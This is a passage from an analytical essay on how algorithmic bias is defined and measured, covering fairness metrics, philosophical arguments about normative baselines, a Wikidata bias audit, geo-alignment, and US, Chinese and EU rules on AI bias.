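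If this is right, the impossibility theorems are less troubling, because they mostly show that a fair program can't have certain properties it doesn't need. Unequal error rates could still be a reason to look for a fault.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) challenges the analogy between coins and people, summarising a reply written with Eleonora Viganò and two other colleagues. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, but a defendant's risk score usually comes from how other people with similar records behaved, and the defendant may object to being judged by their behaviour. People also have no label that everyone accepts as their true chance of reoffending.

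Calibration may also be too weak to be the only criterion. In the abstract of a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel says that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". For example, a lender could ignore applicants' own finances and score each one by their district's average repayment rate. Those scores could be calibrated for every ethnic group and still lead the lender to turn away reliable people from poor districts. But Goel does not defend the other criteria either, and warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

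Hedden's argument weakens the case for treating any gap as proof of unfairness. It does not make the choice of measure technical, because it starts from a judgment that the coin program is fair.

### The world as it is and the world as it should be

Choosing a measure often means choosing a target. Predictive parity and calibration compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they start from the world as it is. Kraft and Usbeck explain that demographic parity assumes equal predictions for different groups are ideal. It can therefore count a program as biased for correctly describing an unequal reality, such as the record of US presidents.

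An operator who wants a program to reflect "the world as it is" also has to decide what it should be accurate about. Kraft and Usbeck report that researcher is the most common occupation in Wikidata, although only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers. A program that reproduced Wikidata's proportions would match the database but badly misrepresent the workforce.

An experiment described in the survey shows how the same change can look good or bad depending on the target. Radstok and colleagues added entries about women to a knowledge graph until the five most common occupations had equal numbers of men and women. A model trained on the new data predicted more women, which someone who only wanted more women in the results would call an improvement. But the gap between the share of women in the data and the share in the predictions grew, so Kraft and Usbeck call the model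 less accurate and less fair.

Researchers often do not state their target. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language-processing programs. They found that the papers' motivations were "often vague, inconsistent, and lacking in normative reasoning", and that the measures were often poorly matched to them. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, papers on the same task used different notions of bias and so took different approaches to reducing it. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

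The survey shows that the norms were unstated, not that they were bad. But an operator who adopts a published measure also adopts its unstated norm. Anyone who reports a demographic parity distance of 0.30 in the scientist example simply as "bias" assumes that the groups should have equal rates.

### A list of forbidden information

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) tries to include the norm in the definition of harmful bias. Resnik says that, in a general sense, a system is biased to the extent that its output depends on prior tendencies rather than the case at hand. This kind of bias is everywhere and is often useful. Resnik defines harmful bias by comparing a system's output when it uses all its information about a case with its output without whatever is "normatively unacceptable to use", such as information about protected groups.

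Let r_f(a) be the full information about a case a, r_n(a) the permitted part of it, and o the output. The difference is:

D(P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose a careers program recommends nursing to an applicant with a probability of 0.8 when its input says she is a woman, and 0.5 when it doesn't. If medicine is the only other option, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, whereas it would be zero if her gender made no difference.

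Resnik's published formula takes the inverse of this divergence, which would give the highest score to a system that made no use of the forbidden information. The inverse appears to be a mistake carried over from the definition of general bias. Without it, the formula matches Resnik's description.

Even the corrected formula can't be computed until someone decides what belongs in r_n(a). The data don't supply the answer, as Resnik shows with three statements that are all statistically true in the United States today: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two just happen to be true. Nobody minds if a program uses blue clothing to recognise nurses, but a party guest who assumed that a woman in a dress was more likely than a man in a suit to be a nurse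 would cause offence.

A language model learns all three the same way, from how often words occur together. Resnik grants that a model can describe the difference between them when asked, but argues that nothing in its basic training makes it treat them differently. Whether information is acceptable can also depend on how it is used. A shop planning its stock before a nurses' ball could reasonably rely on the statistic about dresses. Anyone writing a list of forbidden information would therefore have to specify which uses of each item are forbidden.

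### Bias as a difference in accuracy

Bias can also be defined without a norm. On a descriptive definition, an algorithm is biased if its predictions are more accurate for some groups than for others. The philosophers David Danks and Alex John London use "bias" more broadly, for any deviation from a standard, whether statistical, legal or moral. As Edenberg and Wood report, they add that some biases are harmless and that others can help correct an unfair bias.

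This lets people who disagree about justice still agree that a medical program detects a disease in 97% of the patients who have it in one group and 100% in another. They can then argue separately about whether anyone needs to act on the difference.

Edenberg and Wood object that the public usually means injustice when it complains about bias. If every deviation from a standard is a bias, nobody can ever eliminate it, and people who resist change can dismiss a demand for unbiased algorithms as naive. Their objection is to the word rather than the measurement, so a developer could meet it by reporting "a three-point difference in detection rates" without calling it bias.

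A harder problem is that accuracy can be measured in more than one way. COMPAS was about equally accurate for black and white defendants when measured by precision, but not when measured by false positive rate. Anyone who defines bias as a difference in accuracy has to choose a measure, and Chouldechova's formula shows that this choice can change whether a system counts as biased.

### The bank loan argument

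*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophical paper, argues that people who call an algorithm biased are often imposing a contested view of justice on others. It opens with a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The algorithm approves a smaller share of applicants from an ethnic minority, which widens the wealth gap between groups. Approval rates are equal, however, among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work, and they are in fact less likely to repay.

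Some people would say the algorithm is unbiased because it assesses repayment correctly. Others would call it biased because it makes an unjust inequality worse, or because injustice helped produce the difference in repayment.

According to the paper, when a regulator, an ethics committee or a group of activists calls an algorithm biased, they make a moral demand, because they imply that somebody must fix it, restrict it or compensate people. Under the paper's requirement of public justification, people who try to exercise power over others may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are pushing others around, as they would be if they demanded that everyone keep the Sabbath.

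Disagreement counts as reasonable in the paper only if it would persist even when both sides reasoned flawlessly, had equally good evidence and were morally motivated. The paper therefore concludes that many ordinary policies, including teaching evolution and some vaccine mandates, are not subject to reasonable disagreement, because people who reject them have made a mistake or lack some evidence.

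The paper argues that common definitions of algorithmic bias fail the test because they assume that justice requires equality. Under one healthcare definition, for example, an algorithm is biased when it compounds existing inequities. Egalitarians hold that inequality is always at least partly wrong, but other people think that justice means giving priority to the worst off, ensuring that everybody has enough, or protecting people from force and fraud. The paper considers at least some of these views reasonable and concludes that nobody may impose the egalitarian one.

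It also argues that contributing to an unjust situation is not always wrong. Taylor Swift benefits from prejudices about race and looks, and her ticket sales may widen unjust inequalities, but it would be odd to say that she does wrong by selling tickets. A bank or a clinic might likewise add to an inequality without having a duty to correct it.

The paper proposes to call an algorithm biased against a group only if it meets three conditions:

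- It is less accurate for that group than for others.
- Its use violates distributive justice even by the most permissive reasonable standard.
- Nobody could reasonably deny that this violation involves the algorithm's users neglecting their responsibilities.

### Testing the proposed definition

The paper tests its definition on a program that detects diabetic eye disease. Trained staff working without the program detect 90% of serious cases. The program detects 97% of cases in one ethnic group, M, and 100% in everyone else. More people in group M get treatment than before, but the gap between the groups grows. A strict egalitarian would forbid the program, while someone who thinks justice means ensuring everybody has enough would see nothing wrong with it. Reasonable people disagree, so on this definition nobody should call the program biased.

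If the program detected only 89% of cases in group M, using it would leave these patients worse off than ordinary care would. The different theories agree that the program would then count as biased. A libertarian can object that patients expect at least the normal standard of care, so giving them less deceives them. A utilitarian can object that doctors would do better to use the program only for the other patients. Doctors also have a clear duty to meet the standard of care.

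These verdicts are plausible, but the definition handles the bank loan case less well. The algorithm predicts repayment correctly, so if it is equally accurate for both groups, it does not meet the first condition, and the question of justice never comes up. But the two sides disagreed about whether accuracy is enough. The condition also assumes an agreed measure of accuracy, and there was none in the COMPAS case.

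The definition also has trouble with some of the paper's own examples. The paper says a workable account of bias must cover some practices that harm a group without treating its members differently, and it mentions the literacy tests officials once used to keep black Americans from voting. A literacy test does not predict anything, so it is unclear how a condition about predictive accuracy would apply.

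The paper considers the objection that its standard is too permissive. Suppose a lender's algorithm rejects a black applicant and accepts a white one with the same risk. A libertarian might say that this involves no force or fraud and so violates no one's rights. The paper replies that it is unreasonable to think such discrimination is not wrong at all, because anyone who thinks so would have to deny that discrimination harms or disrespects people, or deny that this matters. Libertarians who only oppose legal bans on discrimination can still support social pressure against it, and calling an algorithm biased is a form of social pressure.

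Another objection is that the requirement favours the status quo. The bank can keep its algorithm without anyone's agreement, but its critics may demand a change only if no reasonable person could disagree. When reasonable views conflict, the least demanding one prevails, which usually suits whoever benefits from present arrangements. A defender of the paper could reply that the critics are trying to direct the bank's conduct, whereas the bank is making its own decisions. This reply is convincing for a small firm with many competitors, but much weaker for a government agency or a bank that applicants can't avoid, since these also exercise power over people who might reasonably object.

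Edenberg and Wood offer a less restrictive way of dealing with disagreement. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who expected people in a free society to keep disagreeing about justice. For Rawls, a law can be legitimate even though some reasonable people oppose it, if its supporters justify it with shared values such as freedom and equality. He also thought any reasonable theory of justice must treat racial discrimination and religious intolerance as unjust. A regulator could then ask the bank to consider its effect on equal opportunity, even if libertarians objected. Edenberg and Wood worry that people will otherwise use philosophical disagreement as an excuse to ignore clear harms.

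The paper acknowledges that its definition would become stricter and more egalitarian if someone showed classical liberalism and libertarianism to be unreasonable. Requiring public justification therefore still involves a normative choice about which views count as reasonable.

Even if the argument succeeds, it limits what people can demand of others, not what operators do with their own systems. According to the paper, a chief executive who decides her company's algorithm is too biased to use is not imposing her will on anyone. A law requiring all lenders to satisfy demographic parity would need public justification, and by the same reasoning, so would a law prohibiting developers from debiasing their models.

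### Leaving a language model as it is

If every target is contestable, it may seem safest to leave a model alone. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) make a limited case for doing so. They distinguish descriptive accuracy (representing something as it is) from normative correctness (representing it as it ought to be). To show why descriptive accuracy can matter morally, they imagine a camera, the iBlur, that automatically blurs wrongdoing. If it filmed a robbery, it would hide the robber's face from the police.

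A debiased model might hide evidence in the same way. In 2018, women led about 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Google later changed its image search for "CEO" to show more women. Deery and Bailey suggest that this could remove a stereotype but also make the real disparity harder to notice. They do not say that Google was wrong, and they doubt that its original search results were accurate. They see a dilemma only when a model is biased because it is accurate, since debiasing it may withhold useful information but leaving it alone may spread the bias.

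How much a model's outputs can be corrected depends on the task. A program that writes captions for a speech has to include the speaker's sexist remarks, or the audience can't hold the speaker to account. But when someone asks a chatbot how obedient a wife should be, it doesn't need to repeat such remarks as its own answer. Deery and Bailey therefore prefer to leave the underlying model accurate and correct its outputs where the task allows.

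Google Translate made such a correction in 2018. The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" can mean either "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor". The program used to choose "he", but it now offers both, which makes the translation more accurate without losing any information. The correction was limited, though. When Deery and Bailey entered a Turkish passage about John's brother, who is a nurse, the program produced "She is a nurse". This translation was both stereotyped and wrong, so fixing it would make it both fairer and more accurate.

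The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has more directly defended models that have not been debiased. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues criticised large language models for reproducing bias. Goldberg replied that these critics wanted models to reflect the world as they thought it should be. He considered it "at least as valid" for a model to reflect how people use language in its training texts.

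But a developer still has to choose the texts. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia under-represent marginalised people, partly because of how they moderate discussions, and that filtering the training data then favours some prejudiced voices. A model trained on these texts might accurately describe the language of those sites and still misrepresent how people in general speak. Deery and Bailey point out that bias would remain even in a model trained on everything people had ever said or written. If people have mostly called nurses "she", so will the model. The developer would have decided that past usage should guide what the model writes.

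That decision is also normative. Neuman (2026) says in *Justice After Identity* that any judgment of bias "presupposes a normative baseline", such as equal treatment, need or the repair of past wrongs. Someone who calls an unaltered model unbiased is using the training texts as the baseline. Neuman applies the same point to models that developers have trained to speak of rights, tolerance and inclusion. Those values may be defensible, but calling the models unbiased would treat one historical morality as the neutral standard for judging all others.

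This reply counters the view that leaving a model alone avoids a choice. It does not refute Goldberg, who claimed only that his view was as valid as the alternative. An unaltered model is the right tool for a linguist who wants to study prejudice in everyday speech.

It is also unclear what leaving a model alone would involve. After a language model has learned from its texts, developers usually train it further, for example by having people rate its answers and rewarding the model for the ones they prefer. Neuman notes that this procedure depends on whose judgments count. A developer who wanted to avoid debiasing would have to decide whether to use those ratings, and what to do when the raters preferred the less stereotyped answer.

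## Norms that differ between countries and governments

Operators can remove only the attributes they think of, and those depend partly on where they live. One example is caste, a hereditary group, found mainly in South Asia, that traditionally set a person's social rank and limited whom they could marry and what work they could do. India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate on grounds of "religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth", so anyone listing sensitive attributes for an Indian system would probably include caste. Lists made elsewhere often omit it. For example, caste is not among the five attributes in the English prompts that Martra and colleagues used to search for biased neurons.

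A developer could work through all five and still release a model that links menial work with Dalits, whom higher castes once treated as untouchable. Deleting every mention of caste from the training data would not be enough, because many Indian surnames indicate caste. Arduini and colleagues similarly found that their embedding still captured gender after they removed the gender triples.

Legal lists differ too. The table gives the characteristics in one provision from each of four legal systems.

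| Provision | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Constitution of India, Article 15 | religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth |
| US Civil Rights Act of 1964, Title VII (employment) | race, colour, religion, sex, national origin |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or any other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age, sexual orientation |
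| China's 2023 rules on generative AI, Article 4 | ethnicity, belief, country, region, sex, age, occupation, health |

Other laws add to some of these lists. In the United States, for example, separate statutes cover age and disability.

Laws that list different protected characteristics can still reflect the same norm. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to name caste in the state's civil rights law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that existing law already prohibited caste discrimination. He and the bill's supporters all opposed this discrimination but disagreed about whether the law needed to name it. Much of the variation between lists may have a similar explanation. People in many countries think it wrong to penalise someone for their birth, but they know different local forms of this discrimination, which a developer can learn about by asking them.

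Other differences are harder to resolve because countries disagree about what fairness requires. India reserves places in public universities and government jobs for members of historically oppressed castes, so a program that checks eligibility has to use caste. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against two universities that considered race in admissions. An operator who removed information about group membership from an admissions system would follow the American approach but violate the Indian one.

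### An audit of 21 regions

*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (Das, Soni and colleagues, 2025) examines how bias varies by place. Its method, AuditLP, tests link prediction, in which a program fills in missing triples. The study grouped people by citizenship into 20 countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Nigeria and Brazil, plus the Arabian Peninsula as a single region. The sensitive attributes were gender and age. The study included only men and women because Wikidata records very few people of other genders. It defined "young" as 19 to 45 and "old" as 60 to 90, leaving a gap to keep the groups distinct.

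For each region and occupation, they hid the occupation of half the people who had it, keeping the ratio of men to women. They trained an embedding on the remaining triples. A classifier then used the embedding to predict whether a person had the occupation. Das and colleagues compared how often it was right about men and about women:

true positive rate = people whom the program correctly assigns to the occupation ÷ everyone tested who has it

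They called an occupation male-biased if this rate was higher for men by more than a set margin. If the rates were equal, they compared how often the program wrongly assigned the occupation to men and to women. "Male-biased" therefore describes the program's errors, and most people in a male-biased occupation need not be men.

The researchers repeated the test with four kinds of embedding. Averaged over all regions and occupations, the gaps were modest. The true positive rate was 0.90 for men and 0.86 for women with TransE, 0.90 and 0.81 with the newer GeKC, and 0.85 for both with CompGCN. Results for individual regions varied more. Engineer, doctor and economist were male-biased in France, Germany and Spain, while film actor was neutral in Argentina, Brazil, Canada and several other countries.

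Das and colleagues then counted how many occupations in each region fell into each category and used a program to group the regions by these counts. They report that the groups match the division between the Global North and the Global South (roughly, richer and poorer countries) whichever embedding they used. With one embedding, TransE, average income per person was about $44,800 in the first group, $30,600 in the second and $11,800 in the third.

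The match is looser than the paper's title suggests. In the gender results, CompGCN and GeKC both put New Zealand and South Korea with the South. GeKC also put Spain there, and CompGCN put Brazil with the North. Differences in the amount of data may also explain part of the pattern. The paper describes adding up occupations without adjusting for how many each region has, and notes that the United States, Germany and France have many more entries than smaller regions. Grouping regions by how thoroughly Wikidata covers them might produce similar groups.

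The labels for individual occupations are even less reliable. The audit included any occupation with at least two men and two women. If a region had ten women in an occupation, only about one would be in the final test, and a single mistake could change the women's rate from 100% to zero. Das and colleagues suggest that intellectual work is male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, and that physical work shows the reverse. But with TransE, businessperson, physician and photographer appear on both lists.

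The audit suggests that an operator who identifies biased occupations in American data can't assume that the same occupations are biased in India. It does not show that norms vary, because Das and colleagues applied one norm everywhere, that error rates should be equal for men and women. They also assumed that the occupations they flagged would be neutral in an unbiased system, and they chose which attributes to audit. They did not cover caste, although India was one of the regions and most of the team worked there, and they give ethnicity and religion as examples for future work.

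### Geo-alignment

*Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes geo-alignment, a way to build local norms into AI systems. Janowicz was also the lead author on the 2018 warning. The paper asks who decides "what, how, and to what degree to debias", and notes that what people consider appropriate, truthful or legal varies between regions. Most image generators, for example, draw wedding dresses as white, though brides in several cultures wear red or yellow.

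Let q be a user's question and g the place and time. L(o | q, g) is the probability that each possible output o should have if the system answers appropriately for that place, and S(o | q, g) is the probability that the system actually gives it. The system is geo-aligned if, for every question and every place:

D(L(· | q, g), S(· | q, g)) < ε

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and ε is the tolerance, the largest acceptable difference.

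Their example is pseudoephedrine, a decongestant. Some countries sell it over the counter, others require a prescription or ban it, and sports authorities restrict it as a performance-enhancing drug. When they tried several AI systems in June 2025, some gave only the American answer and none mentioned sport. For a user in the United States who asks whether the drug is available over the counter, they invent these probabilities:

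| Answer | Locally appropriate | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with an ID | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| It requires a prescription | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Be careful with doping rules | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

For D they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Resnik did for harmful bias. The two results are:

System 1: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.998) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.001) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.001) ≈ 0.77

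System 2: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.03

System 2 is much closer to the local distribution. Nearly all of System 1's divergence comes from the term for prescriptions, which is 0.75 because System 1 almost never mentions them. If it never mentioned them, its divergence would be infinite. The measure therefore heavily penalises a system for omitting an answer that L includes.

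Janowicz and colleagues reject listing every reasonable answer as a way to avoid estimating L, because the rules on pseudoephedrine differ between US states and keep changing, and a user doesn't want pages of legal text. They acknowledge that L can be hard to estimate, since regions can have vague boundaries or little data, some questions are rare, and the right tolerance may depend on the question. They hope that models can learn from geography, because neighbouring places tend to have similar customs and laws. That will often help, but it would fail badly for North and South Korea. They allow for such cases by noting that the relevant distance need not be physical.

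### Who defines the appropriate answer

A deeper problem is what L is supposed to measure. The pseudoephedrine example is an easy case because the correct answer depends on where the user is, so a system that applies Oregon's law in Oregon is accurate. Other questions have the same correct answer everywhere, but in some places people may not want to hear it or the law may forbid giving it.

For those questions, L could stand for what most local people believe, what local law permits, or what local people would accept if they were well informed and free to speak. These can differ widely. Suppose a survey in one district found that 70% of people thought Dalits unsuited to medicine. A system that matched local opinion would express this prejudice about 70% of the time, even though India's constitution forbids caste discrimination and most Dalits in the district would reject the prejudice.

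The formula could also favour repression. Suppose two countries claim a region and one of them makes it illegal to mention the other's claim. If L follows that law, the official answer has a probability of 1 and the other has 0. A system that always gives the official answer has a divergence of 0, while one that gives each country's claim half the time scores worse, with a divergence of 1 × ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69. The measure penalises leaving out an answer only if L includes it, and a government that controls L can exclude it.

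Janowicz and colleagues' paper allows for this, though it doesn't propose it. They list illegal outputs among those a system should avoid, and they say that nobody can generate statements about Kashmir without understanding the user's origin and location. They compare this to Google Maps, which draws different borders for users in different countries. A defender of geo-alignment could reply that an answer can be legally required without being appropriate, and so exclude repressive laws from L. But then whoever estimates L needs a non-local standard, such as freedom of expression, for judging local laws.

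### The American order against "woke AI"

Governments have begun to set these standards themselves. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first requirement, truth-seeking, is that models answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

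The order treats some debiasing as a source of bias. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. This matches the behaviour of Google's Gemini in early 2024, which Janowicz and colleagues also criticise. They give the example of Gemini drawing black and female Nazi soldiers because of attempts to increase the representation of women and ethnic minorities. People with very different politics can agree that such images are wrong because they misrepresent the historical record.

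The order's definition of DEI covers much more. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, but also "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Google altered representation when it changed its image search to show more female CEOs, but there is no single correct picture of a CEO that the new results could contradict. Many scholars use the concept of systemic racism, and others reject it. The order is not neutral between the two groups, because it names the concept as part of an ideology and gives no example from the other side of politics.

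The order is milder than its title in two respects. It applies to government purchases and states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. It also lets vendors satisfy the second principle by disclosing ideological judgments, such as by publishing the standing instructions they give a model. On this reading, a company could sell the government a debiased model if it explained what it had done.

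### From principles to contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on December 11, 2025. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, including a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

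In practice, most of the requirements concern paperwork. An agency must ask each vendor for four things: 

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data
- guides for users
- a way for users to send feedback

If it needs more information, it can ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the vendor's own tests for bias. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any other government, whether a US state or a foreign country.

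The memo sets no score that a model must reach to count as neutral. Hickok (2026) criticised it for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Even a vendor's honest tests can reflect its choice of measure. But a fixed federal test of neutrality would also be a problem, because officials would decide which answers to political questions are balanced.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. It released a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, this draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system complied. A second draft in June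 required them to "ensure" it. The June draft also replaced the reference to DEI with the broader term "ideological dogma" and listed ways a developer might introduce such dogma, including the choice of training data and fine-tuning.

Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology companies with serious concerns about the draft, and that the unbiased AI principles were one of the points in dispute. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. A contractor who must "ensure" that a model never favours a dogma is making a promise about every answer the model will give, but nobody has defined "dogma" and no developer can check every answer in advance.

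The final clause is much weaker on this point. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in the model's output.

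However, the government kept broad powers. It may test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government" and suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley (2026) notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations and that formal rulemaking will follow.

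The reactions in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) were mostly relieved. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University and whose exclamation became the title, said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the shorter clause left less room for political misuse, but that an administration could still interpret "objectivity" to suit its agenda.

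The Pentagon was writing the original phrase into its contracts in the same month that another part of the government largely abandoned it. A memorandum of October 20, 2026 gives Pentagon buyers three templates for applying the principles: one for choosing which documents to request, one for instructing bidders and one for the contract. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that buyers may adapt the wording to the risks of each purchase but that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

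### The Federal Trade Commission and Colorado

The measures above apply to what the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, so its proposal of July 1, 2026 would apply to products that anyone can use. Trump had ordered the proposal in December 2025, in a separate executive order on state AI laws.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. It argues that consumers reasonably expect certain things of an AI system, such as an attempt at the best answer, so a company that steers the system towards some other aim without telling them may be deceiving them. The company may be able to avoid this by describing the system's aims truthfully.

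The proposal singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the commission wrote in a news release (FTC, 2026) "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to advance the state's ideological objectives. The commission is concerned about liability for disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* that, in the commission's view, a company might have to suppress a correct result to avoid an unequal outcome. Complying with Colorado's law would then be no defence against a federal charge of deception.

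The dispute resembles the choice between the classifiers in the scientist example. A company would have to change some correct predictions to make its program predict "scientist" at equal rates in groups A and B. Colorado might have reason to welcome the smaller gap, while the FTC would object if users expected the most accurate predictions and did not know about the change. The principle that companies should not secretly alter results is reasonable, and in theory it would apply equally to a company that tilted its chatbot towards the president's views. But it works only where people agree on what counts as accurate. Measures of accuracy can conflict, as they did for COMPAS, and the FTC would have to choose one before it could call a result suppressed.

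The EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposed statement. It argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by letting the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and said the option of adding a disclaimer makes this problem worse. The EFF also argued that the commission lacks the authority to override state laws that Congress has left in place, and that vague rules invite officials to pressure developers informally.

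### Rival complaints of censorship

Supporters and opponents of these measures both say they are resisting censorship. When Trump signed the 2025 order, Michigan Public (2025) reported that his supporters had increasingly complained that chatbots' safety guardrails censor conservative views. A week later, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. In *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for "Woke AI"*, Ludwig (2026) accused the FTC of moving to censor models "trained to recognize historical injustices".

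The two sides partly mean different things by "censorship". Supporters object to companies removing views from their products, while critics object to a government using contracts or the threat of prosecution to influence what companies remove. Both could be right, since a company might suppress conservative opinions and a government might respond by suppressing others. The critics' argument is stronger in that a government can punish a company, whereas a user who dislikes one chatbot can usually try another. But that advantage is smaller when a few companies supply most of the chatbots.

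The order also concerns purchases, and any customer may decide what to buy. An agency that wants a model to summarise reports without political commentary is not silencing anyone. The Brennan Center's prediction depends on companies changing the models they offer to the public to win federal contracts. They may not need to, because they might instead release separate "anti-woke" versions with fewer safeguards, as the technologist Neil Sahota told Michigan Public. He also said the industry was deeply worried about "very nebulous measures", and companies were still making that objection to the GSA draft a year later.

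Norms may differ not only between countries, as the 2018 warning said, but also within one country and over time. Colorado and the U.S. federal government disagree, and a later administration could reverse the 2025 order. A developer who wanted to follow "the American norm" would have to choose between the state and federal positions, and decide which date's version to use.

### China's two demands

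China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research that stays inside a company or university. Article 4 contains two requirements related to bias.

Services must uphold "core socialist values". They may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity. The same passage bans ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false and harmful information.

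Providers must also take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, build and improve models, and offer services. The table above lists the eight grounds this covers. Some reflect local concerns. Region, for example, matters in a country where people from some provinces face prejudice when they look for work elsewhere.

A model can satisfy both demands. For example, it can give a Tibetan and a Han Chinese applicant the same job advice and also refuse to discuss Tibetan independence. But the rule against discrimination does not protect the opinion that the first rule excludes, because the Chinese list omits political opinion, which the EU Charter includes. The Chinese text also shows that a requirement to reduce bias need not conflict with political control, and a provider can use the same filters and training methods for both.

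In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a technical standard that added numerical targets to the rules. Developers had to keep two sets of test questions, each with at least 500. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and at most 5% in the other. The second set included questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer couldn't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive subject. The model also had to give acceptable answers. The refusal rates were precise, but applying them depended on someone's judgment of which questions belonged in each set.

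China names the values that a model must uphold. The American order calls its standard neutrality, although its definition of DEI takes a side on contested ideas. The Chinese rules are more open about their norms, but they are also more restrictive. They cover every public service and ban a wide range of political content, while the American order covers only federal purchases and leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else.

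### The European Union's duties on bias

The EU AI Act deals with bias mainly through duties on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets into a university. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. An ordinary chatbot does not fall under this article unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

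The article also sets a requirement similar to geo-alignment but more limited. The data must reflect the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A hospital in Portugal could therefore object to a diagnostic program whose developer had used only Finnish patients. The requirement covers local conditions and doesn't oblige developers to make the program match local opinions.

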